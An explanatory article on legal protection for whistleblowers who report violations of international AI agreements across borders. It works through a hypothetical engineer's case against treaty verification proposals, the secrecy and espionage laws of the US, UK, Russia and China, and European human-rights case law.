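# Legal protection for whistleblowers who report violations across borders

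## Insiders as a check on international AI agreements

A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing through work and discloses it to someone who can act on it. Many countries have anti-retaliation laws, which forbid employers, and sometimes officials, from punishing people for such reports and give those who are punished a remedy. These laws are mostly written for cases in which the worker, the employer and the office receiving the report are in the same country. Cross-border reports fall outside this pattern because the whistleblower tells a foreign government or an international body, or reports from one country about conduct in another. One country's law may then protect a disclosure that can send the same person to prison under another country's secrecy, trade-secret or data-export law.

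Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence have made the problem more important. States that signed one might promise, for example, not to train AI models above a certain size, and each would want evidence that the others were keeping the promise. Gathering and checking that evidence is called verification. Several of the more detailed proposals rely partly on insiders for verification, but current law protects these people unevenly or not at all.

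### Five questions about one engineer

A hypothetical engineer works at an AI company, and her country has joined a treaty that forbids training runs above a fixed amount of computation. A training run is the long calculation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produces an AI model. While tracing a fault, she finds that part of the company's computing cluster has been working on a forbidden run for weeks, that the company omits the run from the logs it gives to inspectors, and that officials in her own government know. She wants to tell the treaty body, the international organization that checks compliance. Whether any law protects her depends on the answers to five questions.

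1. Who reports? Statutes list the people they cover. An employee nearly always qualifies. A contractor, a supplier's technician or a government official may not, and a security clearance often brings a separate and stricter set of rules.
2. What does she report? Most laws protect reports of certain kinds of wrongdoing, and a breach of a treaty may count for nothing unless a national statute also forbids the conduct. The usual standard is reasonable belief: she needs good grounds to think the report true, even if it proves wrong. It also matters whether she describes the run or hands over the company's code.
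3. To whom? Most laws protect only reports to the receiving bodies they name. A national regulator is a typical entry on that list, and a foreign ministry or a treaty body is not.
4. Under which country's law? She may hold one nationality, work in a second country and have an employer based in a third. The state that would protect her and the state that would prosecute her need not be the same one.
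5. Against what harm? Back pay and reinstatement are remedies for dismissal. They do little for someone facing a criminal charge, a cancelled passport or threats to her parents, all of which are retaliation too.

Her position is much harder than an ordinary whistleblower's because her government is helping with the deception. The office that would normally receive her report answers to the people she is reporting. If the company were deceiving the state instead, she could legally report it to a domestic regulator.

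### What a treaty gives a person

A treaty is a set of promises between states, so it may not protect a whistleblower directly. If a treaty has a clause forbidding governments to punish whistleblowers, a government that has joined it and jails one breaks its promise to the other governments, which can protest or impose sanctions. The constitutional law of the whistleblower's country determines whether she can rely on the clause in her own defence.

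In some countries, judges apply a ratified treaty directly if its terms are precise enough. In others, including Britain, a treaty generally gives individuals no rights in court until parliament has legislated. American courts apply some treaties directly but class others as non-self-executing, meaning that no court will apply them until Congress has passed a law to carry them out. Much depends on the wording, because judges tend to read a clause under which states undertake to do something in future as an instruction to the legislature.

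If a treaty's protection for whistleblowers is not part of national law, a judge may apply only the ordinary secrets statute. An engineer who correctly reports a violation could then go to prison even though the treaty's text supports her. To give her a defence, the legislature would have to write the treaty's protection into national law and make it override the secrecy offence.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system do not protect informants from government retaliation, so informants have only the protections that the state itself provides, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty is meant to protect informants better. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants to halt the development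 of AI far more capable than humans.

### Why AI agreements want insiders

The most detailed argument for using insiders is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American policy research institute. It draws on 18 expert interviews and covers how states could check each other's large AI projects, those that use thousands of chips for months, when the state under inspection is determined to cheat. It describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built.

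The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could get around them until researchers have made substantial progress on many open problems, and some versions would require new or redesigned hardware. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology and has plenty of precedent in financial regulation, so states could set one up quickly. But nobody knows how well it would work. That depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal they are, and a government could restrict the work to a small, vetted group and watch them closely.

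Some violations are harder to confine to a few people than others. Baker and colleagues list the people involved in a hidden run on a known cluster, like the one the engineer found: the researchers and engineers who work on it, the staff who manage the cluster, the officials who ordered it and whoever falsifies the records. A secret data centre also involves construction crews, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and people in finance and procurement. Insiders can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, because someone has to design the flaw in the chip or tamper with the sensor.

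An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), lists whistleblowers among ten verification methods, in the group that a state can use without the suspected state's permission. It also lists cross-border protection as something governments would need to develop, and identifies secrecy and a small organization as the obvious ways to evade detection. Baker and colleagues agree that a whistleblower programme could run without the other state's cooperation, but think its most useful parts, such as regular meetings between staff and inspectors or agreed limits on what staff may disclose, could not. Consent also matters legally, because a government that has not consented to a reporting channel will probably call its use espionage, while one that has consented has at least conceded that using it is legitimate.

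Insiders would be even more valuable for enforcing rules on research than for enforcing rules on large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models. Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight high-end chips supply. No known method could find every cluster of that size worldwide. Scher sorts 28 verification mechanisms by priority and puts whistleblowers first for finding covert projects, ahead of intelligence gathering, although Scher weighed the benefits and drawbacks informally.

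### How many people would know

The argument that insiders can act as a check depends on there being many potential witnesses. As a rough measure, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers on three models from 2023 and 2024. Scher and colleagues later made similar counts that include newer models and Chinese models.

| Model (developer) | Named contributors | Count by |
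|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287, of whom 85 "core" | Baker and colleagues |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529, of whom 222 "core" | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254, of whom 712 "core" | Baker and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 | Scher and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 199 | Scher and colleagues |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 | Scher and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 | Scher and colleagues |

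These figures are imprecise. Companies define "contributor" differently, and the two groups of researchers give different totals for Llama 3 (529 and 559). The lists probably leave out many people who could report something, such as data centre staff and suppliers. They also describe projects that nobody was trying to hide. A government running a forbidden project would use as few people as it could, so the useful number is the minimum a secret run requires, which no public count measures.

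AI is probably lowering the minimum. Baker and colleagues warned in July 2025 that automation could reduce the number of people needed and weaken every method that depends on them. Automation has advanced quickly since then. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, showing that AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

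Many potential witnesses remain. Leading companies still employ thousands of researchers, according to the same article, though there is little public data on how automation is changing their numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track researcher headcount, among other things, partly because a sharp fall could leave decisions about dangerous systems with a handful of people. But even at a company with many researchers, a violator only has to staff one project, and a small trusted team can now do much more than it could in 2024. Scher describes the end point of this trend as a level of AI capability beyond which most AI research needs computing power but no human experts.

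Some people would remain even then. Baker and colleagues mention organizational leaders, overseers, and the workers who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest possibly requiring that automated AI engineers be trained to report violations, which a cheating state could undo only by involving humans who might talk. The remaining human witnesses would often know less, though. An electrician can report an undeclared hall full of chips without knowing what the chips are computing. Many of these workers would also be contractors or supplier employees, whom national whistleblower laws do not always cover.

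### The MIRI draft of November 2025

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what whistleblower protection might look like if it were designed from scratch. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Article X contains four provisions on whistleblowers.

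The definition of who qualifies covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information, as well as family members and close associates who help or are at risk. Those who report must act in good faith and give "credible information" about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. They may report to the coalition or to any member state, so a disclosure to a foreign government would count, though apparently not one to a newspaper. It is unclear whether the "credible" requirement covers someone who had good reasons but turned out to be wrong, as the reasonable-belief standard would.

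The second provision obliges member states to prohibit and prevent retaliation. Forbidden measures include dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation, restrictions on movement, imprisonment and "civil or criminal actions". The provision also voids confidentiality agreements that would block a protected report. Read literally, this would stop the engineer's government from prosecuting her under its own secrets law. But she would have difficulty getting a court to consider it, because Article IX requires member states to enact or amend statutes as necessary to punish forbidden research, while Article X has no equivalent requirement to protect the people who report it. Mistreating a whistleblower counts as a violation of the agreement, and the coalition's Executive Council can respond with extra monitoring, a demand to give up AI hardware, or a call for sanctions. These measures put pressure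 on the state but don't free the engineer or compensate her.

The third element is secure channels. The coalition's technical body would run confidential and optionally anonymous reporting lines, member states would connect their own to them, and unauthorized disclosure of a protected identity would be a violation. But another paragraph of the same article requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China, without filtering or withholding anything, so that both can do their own checks. If the engineer works in either country, her report would go to the government she is reporting. The draft allows disclosure of a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but it does not specify which rule prevails. Even without a name, the content of a report from a small team may be enough to identify its author.

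An American or Chinese whistleblower's government might also be able to prevent any follow-up, because inspecting a suspected site requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. An online version of the same text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, would serve her better on these points. It requires only a majority, names an international agency as the recipient of reports, and has no paragraph about passing everything to the two powers.

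Finally, member states would offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, issue safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. This part of the draft deals most directly with a hostile home government, because protection would not depend on that government's conduct once the person has left the country, though leaving might. Scher and colleagues also think the 1951 Refugee Convention may need an amendment or a supplement before reporting on AI clearly qualifies someone as a refugee. They set no financial reward and note that one could look like paying citizens to defect.

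In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rated the feasibility of whistleblower programmes as "High" and estimated that designing and implementing one would take less than a year. The programme they had in mind included asylum guarantees and reporting channels that would withstand intense state surveillance. But "High" means only that they knew of no major technological hurdle, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. The time estimate assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, an assumption they call very optimistic. The slow part is likely to be changing secrecy, employment and asylum law in every member state, rather than developing the technology, and assuming overwhelming political will leaves out that delay.

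### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Evidence on what happens to people who blow the whistle is thin, partly because official programmes keep whistleblowers' names secret. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, of which intelligence is the most common.

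Between 57% and 67% of these 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, depending on whether unclear cases are counted. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half. Four of the 30 (13%) received death threats, and the share could be as high as 23% with the unclear cases included. Three of those four worked for private companies: an aircraft engine maker, a nuclear services firm and a Swiss bank. The fourth case involved the United Nations and the Sudanese government.

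Only four people (13%) are known to have sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but two later lost it. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, while at least 83% of the last ones went to someone outside. If AI insiders behave the same way, many will have raised the matter with a manager before they approach a treaty body, so their employer will have a good idea whom to suspect.

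The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how they differ from people whose reports failed or who kept quiet. It also favours famous cases, which probably explains the low figure for anonymity, because a named person makes a better news story. Retaliation attracts journalists too, so the 57–67% may be too high for whistleblowers in general, though Beri and Baker do not make this point. With only 30 cases, one more or one fewer death threat changes the percentage by about three points.

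Most importantly for cross-border reporting, 73% of the cases took place in the United States, which has a free press, a large whistleblower bar and many anti-retaliation statutes. Someone reporting a secret state project from a country with none of these could fare worse. Such people are also the least likely to appear on a public list of notable whistleblowers, because their government can silence them before their case becomes known.

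## Official secrets and espionage laws

Governments can usually use criminal law to stop insiders from disclosing information. Secrecy offences apply to people who disclose protected information without permission, whoever receives it. Espionage offences, which carry much longer sentences, cover passing information to a foreign state or for its benefit. A whistleblower's report to a treaty body can fall under either type of offence.

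Prosecutors have to show that the information was of a protected kind, that it went to a recipient the law covers, and that the defendant had the required intent or knowledge. The truth of the information is not a defence. If anything, it helps the prosecution, because a false report gives away no secret. None of the offences below has a public-interest defence, under which a court would acquit someone whose disclosure did more good than harm.

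| Offence | Information | Recipient | Intent or knowledge | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 793(d) and (e) | Relating to the national defense | Anyone not entitled to it | Wilful disclosure; for information not in document form, reason to believe it could injure the US or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| US, section 794(a) | Relating to the national defense | A foreign government or any of its agents or citizens | Intent or reason to believe it will injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life; death in some cases |
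| US, section 798 | Classified, on codes and communications intelligence | Anyone unauthorized | Knowing and wilful disclosure | 10 years |
| UK, Official Secrets Act 1989 | Mainly security, defence and international relations | Anyone, without lawful authority | None to prove, but justified ignorance is a defence | 2 years |
| UK, National Security Act 2023, section 1 | Restricted to protect UK safety or interests | Anyone, if there is a link to a foreign power | Knew or should have known the purpose was prejudicial to the UK | Life |
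| Russia, article 275 | State secrets | A foreign state, or a foreign or international organization | Deliberate disclosure | Life |
| Russia, article 275.1 | None needed | The same | Aim of assisting activity known to be against Russia's security | 8 years |
| China, article 111 | State secrets or "intelligence" | Any organization or person outside China | Knew or should have known that it concerned national security | Life; death in the gravest cases |

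The engineer's legal position depends on how these elements apply to a true report made to a treaty body that her own country belongs to.

### United States

The American offences come from the Espionage Act of 1917. Section 793 of the federal criminal code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, applies to information "relating to the national defense" whether or not it is classified. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read that phrase broadly, to include national preparedness in general. Information about an ordinary commercial training run might still not qualify, but a run that officials are hiding from inspectors probably has some security purpose, and prosecutors would have little trouble showing that information about it does.

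Under section 793 the engineer commits a crime if she wilfully gives such information to someone "not entitled to receive it". Her best argument is that a treaty giving inspectors the right to see the company's logs also entitles them to learn what is missing from the logs. The argument would be weak if the treaty were non-self-executing.

Section 794, the more serious offence, covers disclosure "directly or indirectly" to a foreign government. It also lists the "citizen" of any foreign country as a recipient, which describes most of a treaty body's staff, though it does not list international organizations themselves. The prosecution need not show harm to the United States, because an advantage to a foreign nation is enough. Proof that the United States was violating a treaty would give every other member an advantage. A true report could therefore be a crime under either section, and prosecutors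 would largely decide whether the whistleblower faced a ten-year maximum or a life sentence.

Section 798 would apply only if the run involved codes or communications intelligence, for example a model trained to break encryption. It exempts information that a congressional committee lawfully demands. HKS Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law* explains that federal employees can also take classified reports to recipients in Congress who hold the right clearance. Neither route would cover the engineer, who works for a company and would be reporting to a treaty body. Good motives have not kept people out of prison. The same article mentions Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst who served a 45-month sentence for leaking documents on civilian deaths from drone strikes.

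### United Kingdom

Britain has two main statutes, which apply to different people. The *Official Secrets Act 1989* applies mostly to Crown servants (ministers, civil servants, soldiers, police) and government contractors. For most of them, a disclosure is criminal only if it is damaging. Damaging disclosures include those that endanger British interests abroad or are likely to do so. Telling a treaty body that Britain is in breach would probably meet this test. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure is not damaging.

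The 1989 Act would not normally cover a private company's engineer unless an official or contractor had passed her the information. But the Act's definition of a government contractor includes people who supply goods or services under an international agreement, or an arrangement to implement one, if the Secretary of State has certified it. Ministers who certified an AI treaty's verification scheme could therefore bring some company staff under official secrecy, perhaps without meaning to.

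The *National Security Act 2023* applies to anyone, anywhere in the world, but only if the "foreign power condition" is met. Section 32 defines a foreign power as a foreign head of state, government, government agency, governing party, or authority that administers an area abroad. International organizations are not on the list. However, in an official review of the Act, *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*, Hall (2025) thinks that "administering the affairs of an area" could in principle extend to a supranational body such as the European Union. A treaty body that inspects data centres should not count as a foreign power, because it administers no territory.

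A report to a body that is not a foreign power can still meet the condition if the person intends to benefit a foreign power, even without any contact with one. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2023) to the Act interpret intention loosely, so a person who knows that her conduct will benefit a foreign power, and goes ahead, meets the test. The engineer would know that a treaty body shares findings with its members. She could hardly deny it under the MIRI draft, which requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything to Washington and Beijing. A member state's help in making the report could also satisfy the condition, since the Act covers conduct carried out with a foreign power's assistance.

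Prosecutors would also have to prove that she knew, or should have known, that her purpose was prejudicial to the "safety or interests" of the United Kingdom. The courts take this phrase to mean the aims of state policy, which the Crown decides on ministers' advice. That interpretation comes from a case about protesters who tried to ground American warplanes in Essex, and Hall notes that the ruling did not allow for their view that Britain would be safer without nuclear weapons. The engineer could reply that keeping treaties is also British policy. To defeat that argument, the government might have to tell a court that its policy was to break this treaty, which would confirm her report.

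The embarrassment a public trial would cause the government may protect the whistleblower better than the statute does. The Attorney General, a member of the government, must consent to any prosecution. When the House of Commons Library wrote *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, there was less than one prosecution a year under the older Act. But a judge can close the courtroom on national security grounds, which would reduce the embarrassment.

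Parliament has since extended the 2023 Act so that ministers can designate bodies that some provisions then treat much like foreign powers (UK Parliament, *Explanatory Notes* to the bill, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the first three, none of which resembles a treaty body: Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, a group called the Islamic Movement of Companions of the Right, and a Russian military intelligence unit.

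### Russia

Russian law is much clearer, and worse for the whistleblower. Until 2012, article 275 of the Criminal Code defined treason as espionage, giving away state secrets or otherwise helping a foreign state or foreign organization in "hostile activities" against Russia's external security, according to the text included in a critique of the change by the SOVA Center (2012), a Moscow research group. The amendment added international organizations and removed the words "hostile" and "external". The FSB, Russia's security service, wrote the amendment and justified it by claiming that foreign intelligence agencies were actively using such organizations, as Human Rights Watch reported in *Russia: New Treason Law Threatens Rights*.

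Under the 2022 version of Russia's treason article, published by the legal database ConsultantPlus (2022), a citizen commits treason by giving an international organization a state secret learned through work. The article makes no exception for organizations to which Russia belongs. It also isn't limited to organizations directly engaged in intelligence work, although the state news agency TASS described the amendment that way when it took effect in November 2012. The requirement that the activity be directed against Russia's security appears to apply only to a different form of treason, "other assistance". On that reading, an engineer who gives such a secret to a treaty body commits treason whatever her purpose.

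In April 2023 Russian legislators made it an offence to help enforce the decisions of international organizations of which Russia is not a member, according to Interfax's *Putin signs bill on life imprisonment for treason*. The same law raised the maximum sentence for treason, under article 275, from 20 years to life, but left that article without a comparable exception for organizations that Russia has joined.

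The 2022 amendments also added article 275.1, on "confidential cooperation" with a foreign state or organization. It covers a confidential relationship meant to assist activity that the person knows to be against Russia's security, even if no secret changes hands. A prosecutor could describe regular contact with a treaty body's anonymous reporting line in those terms. Russian Life's *FSB's New Treason Trap* (2025) reports 101 cases under the article by September 2025, at least some of them the result of stings. The first defendant got five years for writing to an FSB officer posing as a Ukrainian. A Russian engineer who received a message from a treaty inspector would have to consider that the FSB might have sent it.

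Leaving the country before reporting does not solve the problem, because under another of the 2022 additions, people with access to state secrets who leave in defiance of a travel restriction face up to three years in prison. A person who has committed treason can escape punishment by telling the authorities voluntarily and early enough to help prevent further damage. A whistleblower who became afraid after reporting would therefore have a strong reason to reveal the channel she had used.

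### China

Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who steals, secretly gathers, buys or unlawfully provides state secrets or intelligence for an institution, organization or individual outside the country. The ordinary sentence is five to ten years in prison, with shorter terms for minor cases and ten years to life for especially serious ones. Article 113 allows the death penalty where the harm to the state is particularly grave. A treaty body headquartered abroad is an organization outside the country, and Article 111 does not distinguish between organizations that China has joined and those it has not.

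The offence is broader than its reference to secrets suggests because it also covers "intelligence". A 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court defines this as matters that concern national security and interests and that are not public, or that the rules say should not be. When a court needs to know whether something was a state secret, the secrecy authorities assess it after the disclosure. A defendant can be convicted even if she saw no marking, provided she should have known that the matter concerned national security.

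Two recent revisions have widened the range of information that China's secrecy and espionage laws protect. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents, data and other materials related to national security and interests, in addition to state secrets and intelligence. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, added a category of "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have adverse effects if released. It also still allows officials to classify matters of science and technology and dealings with foreign countries. Those two subjects would cover a hidden training run and the decision to conceal it from inspectors. Reporting them without official permission would very probably be a crime.

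### Classifying the violation itself

In all four countries, the officials who decide what is secret belong to the state that is breaking the treaty. They can declare the forbidden run a defence project, which makes its location, size and purpose protected information. A treaty body needs these facts to establish a breach. In Britain, officials need not classify the information. The *Explanatory Notes* treat a password or a restricted building as enough protection if the restriction is meant to protect the country's safety or interests, and Hall notes that people outside government can impose it.

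Under international law, a state that has promised in a treaty to disclose information cannot lawfully make it secret. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from citing its own law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. But this rule binds governments to one another, and it does not cancel the information's classification under domestic law.

National law sometimes strengthens the reply. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law. The engineer would have to show that officials meant to conceal a violation, while they would point to the military value of the run. She would also have to persuade a judge that breaching the treaty violated American law, which is hard if the treaty is non-self-executing. Even if she proved both points, the order gives individuals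 no rights they can enforce against the government, and sections 793 and 794 do not require that the information be properly classified.

Russia's written law gives the strongest support to the argument that reporting a treaty breach reveals no valid secret. Its 1993 law on state secrets forbids officials to classify facts about lawbreaking by state bodies, and its constitution makes treaties part of national law and ranks them above ordinary statutes. A treaty breach is therefore arguably lawbreaking, which officials may not classify. But a judge would have to accept this argument in a treason trial, probably behind closed doors. British law gives the argument the least support, unless Parliament has legislated to carry out the treaty.

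The reply is most convincing for facts the state has specifically promised to declare, such as the contents of the missing logs. Even there, the promise obliges the government to send the information and does not authorise an employee to do so. National legislation could close that gap. Under the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, a government contractor's disclosure is lawful if it has official authorisation, and ministers can add to the list of bodies that can give it. A government that took an AI treaty seriously could add the treaty body, whose staff could then authorise contractors to report. Civil servants would need a different amendment, because their disclosures are lawful only if they form part of their official duties.

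### Mirzayanov, Nikitin and Vanunu

Three well-known prosecutions involved weapons programmes or their waste. None of the defendants went to a treaty body, so the cases are indirect evidence of how a court would treat the engineer.

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that the institute had produced a powerful new nerve agent while the government was publicly committed to chemical disarmament. The agent belonged to the family now known as Novichok. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov that October, and prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets. His closed trial began in January 1994. He refused to cooperate and spent several weeks in jail, and that March prosecutors dropped the case for lack of a crime.

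Russia had no published law defining state secrets when Mirzayanov's article appeared; a public statute came ten months later. The definitions were in secret government lists, so he could not have looked up the rule he was accused of breaking. The Chemical Weapons Convention would not have helped him either, because Russia signed it only in January 1993, after his arrest, and it took effect in 1997.

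Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on radioactive waste and the dangers of old nuclear submarines in Russia's Northern Fleet. The FSB arrested him in February 1996, held him for about ten months and accused him of treason through espionage and of disclosing state secrets. The charges relied on secret Defence Ministry decrees, including one issued after he had done the work. A St Petersburg court acquitted him in December 1999, finding that the prosecution had relied on secret and retroactive rules. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2000, and its presidium rejected a final challenge that September.

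Nikitin's case is the best evidence that a court can refuse to apply secret or backdated rules, even in a treason trial. He was helped by the constitution, which bars courts from applying unpublished rules that affect people's rights. But clearing his name took more than four years, and he won under the older version of article 275. His report went to a foreign environmental group, and today prosecutors could also use the wider wording on assistance or the offence of confidential cooperation. His acquittal is therefore not a reliable guide to how a Russian court would rule now.

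Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave photographs and a description of the country's secret weapons programme to the *Sunday Times* of London in 1986. Agents of Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, drugged and kidnapped him in Italy, as the HKS Student Policy Review recounts. An Israeli court tried him in closed session and in 1988 convicted him of treason and espionage, although he had given the information to a newspaper rather than a foreign government. He served 18 years, more than half of them in solitary confinement.

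Israel did not need a retroactive rule to prosecute Vanunu, because the nuclear programme was already secret while he worked there, he had undertaken to keep it secret, and Israel's policy was neither to confirm nor to deny that it had nuclear weapons. He also could not argue that the secrecy breached a treaty, because Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel continued to enforce secrecy after his release, when its Supreme Court allowed heavy restrictions on his movement and speech, including bans on travelling abroad and talking to journalists.

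## What separates a protected report from spying and from false evidence

Secrecy laws make little distinction between an engineer who tells a treaty body about one hidden training run and an agent who sells a foreign intelligence service everything she can copy. A law meant to protect the engineer but not the agent has to define the difference itself. It also has to deal with people who make false reports, whether they are lying or honestly mistaken.

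### Reporters, leakers, defectors and recruited sources

Four kinds of people carry secrets out of a state or company. The table describes the typical case of each.

| | Recipient | Content | Motive | Payment | Direction by a foreign service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | A body that can act on the violation | What shows the violation | To have it stopped | None, or a reward under published rules | None |
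| Leaker | The press or the public | Anything from one letter to an archive | Public debate, sometimes a grievance | Usually none | None |
| Defector | A foreign government, after leaving home | Whatever the host wants to know | Safety, conviction or a better life | Often resettlement | Usually none before leaving |
| Recruited source | An intelligence officer, in secret | Whatever the service asks for | Money, belief or fear | Often regular | Yes |

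The best ways to tell a whistleblower from a spy are probably to look at what the person discloses and whether someone else directs the collection. A whistleblower hands over evidence of the violation and then stops, while a recruited source keeps collecting whatever an intelligence service requests. Motive is harder to prove, and honest people often have more than one motive.

Payment is a poor way to tell whistleblowers from spies. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their tips help to bring in, as Baker and colleagues note, and these people are not spies. But a payment from a foreign government looks much more like a bribe, even for the same information.

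A person can also move from one category to another. Suppose the engineer had been selling chip designs to a foreign service for a year when she found the forbidden run and reported it to the treaty body. The sensible approach is to judge each disclosure separately, so that her report is protected and her earlier sales are not. Conversely, if an intelligence officer contacts her after an honest report and she agrees to fetch more documents, she has become a recruited source.

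The hardest case is when the body that receives reports works closely with intelligence agencies. Under *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, the online version of Article X of the MIRI draft, a single division would receive both member states' own intelligence and insiders' reports. Comparing the two would help the division catch errors, but a prosecutor could argue that the engineer had knowingly supplied foreign intelligence services. This mixing is hard to avoid because international agencies depend on states for intelligence. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies.

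### The European court's six criteria

The most developed legal test comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including Britain. The court treats punishment for whistleblowing as a restriction on freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

The test dates from the European Court of Human Rights' *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. In January 2003 he gave a newspaper two letters, one of which suggested that a senior politician was pressing prosecutors to drop a case against four police officers accused of mistreating detainees. His employer dismissed him. The court asked six questions:

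1. Did he have another effective way to get the wrongdoing corrected? An employee should normally go first to a superior or another competent authority, and to the public only as a last resort.
2. How strong was the public interest in the information?
3. Was the information authentic, and had he checked it as carefully as circumstances allowed?
4. How much damage did the disclosure do, and did the public interest outweigh it?
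5. Did he act in good faith? A personal grievance or the hope of gain, including money, weakens the claim to protection.
6. How severe was the punishment, and would it deter others?

Guja won on all six criteria and received €10,000. Moldova had no procedure for reporting wrongdoing at work, and the Prosecutor General had known about the political pressure for six months without resisting it, so Guja was justified in going to a newspaper.

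The court applied the same questions to a case from a secret service in *Bucur et Toma c. Roumanie* (2013). Constantin Bucur worked in a telephone surveillance unit of the Romanian Intelligence Service. He noticed that its register of wiretaps had gaps, that names in it did not match the owners of the phones, and that the unit was listening to many journalists, politicians and businessmen. His head of department reprimanded him for raising these problems. A member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service told him that complaining to the committee would be useless because its chairman was close to the service's director. Bucur held a press conference in May 1996 and played some of the recordings. A military court gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

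Romania argued that the wiretaps were authorized and that Bucur's claims were false, but it refused to show the Strasbourg judges the files, saying they were top secret. The judges held that a state could not simply invoke secrecy, and that the refusal broke Romania's duty to cooperate with the court. They also criticized the Romanian courts for never asking whether the "top secret" classification was justified. They concluded that Bucur had reasonable grounds to believe what he said and that his conviction violated Article 10. The ruling is the best available answer to a government that classifies evidence of its own violations, but it came almost 17 years after the press conference. The court awarded between €7,800 and €20,000 each to Bucur and two people whose calls the service had recorded, according to its *Information Note no. 159* (2013).

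The court revised its test in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, a Frenchman employed by the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. The tax arrangements were legal, and another PwC employee had already exposed the practice in a much larger leak. Luxembourg's appeal court fined Halet €1,000, reasoning that his documents added nothing essential and new. A seven-judge chamber in Strasbourg accepted this reasoning in 2021, but the 17-judge Grand Chamber reversed the chamber's decision by twelve votes to five, as Voorhoof (2023) explains in *Halet v Luxembourg*.

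The Grand Chamber kept the six criteria but changed how courts should apply them. Courts must now weigh all the harm a disclosure causes, including harm to clients and professional secrecy as well as to the employer. The public interest is greatest when the information concerns illegal acts, smaller when it concerns legal but reprehensible ones, and smallest when it only adds to a public controversy. Employees may disclose information outside the organisation without first reporting it internally if internal channels are unreliable, if retaliation is likely, or if the conduct is part of the employer's normal, legal business. The actual working relationship matters more than the worker's legal status, which should help contractors.

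The most useful passage for cross-border reports recognizes that information may be of public interest internationally, or to other states and their citizens. The engineer could argue that every country in the treaty has an interest in learning about the forbidden run. She would also do well on the first criterion because her own government is part of the deception. But all three cases concerned disclosures to the media, so it is uncertain how the court would treat a report to a foreign government. A confidential report to a treaty body should be easier to defend than a press conference because it does less damage. A large reward would count against her under the fifth criterion, which is a problem for any treaty that plans to pay insiders.

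The engineer also could not know beforehand whether she would pass the test, because the court has declined to define "whistleblower" and judges each case on its facts. The test does not apply where it would matter most for AI, since the United States and China are outside the court's jurisdiction and Russia left the Convention in September 2022.

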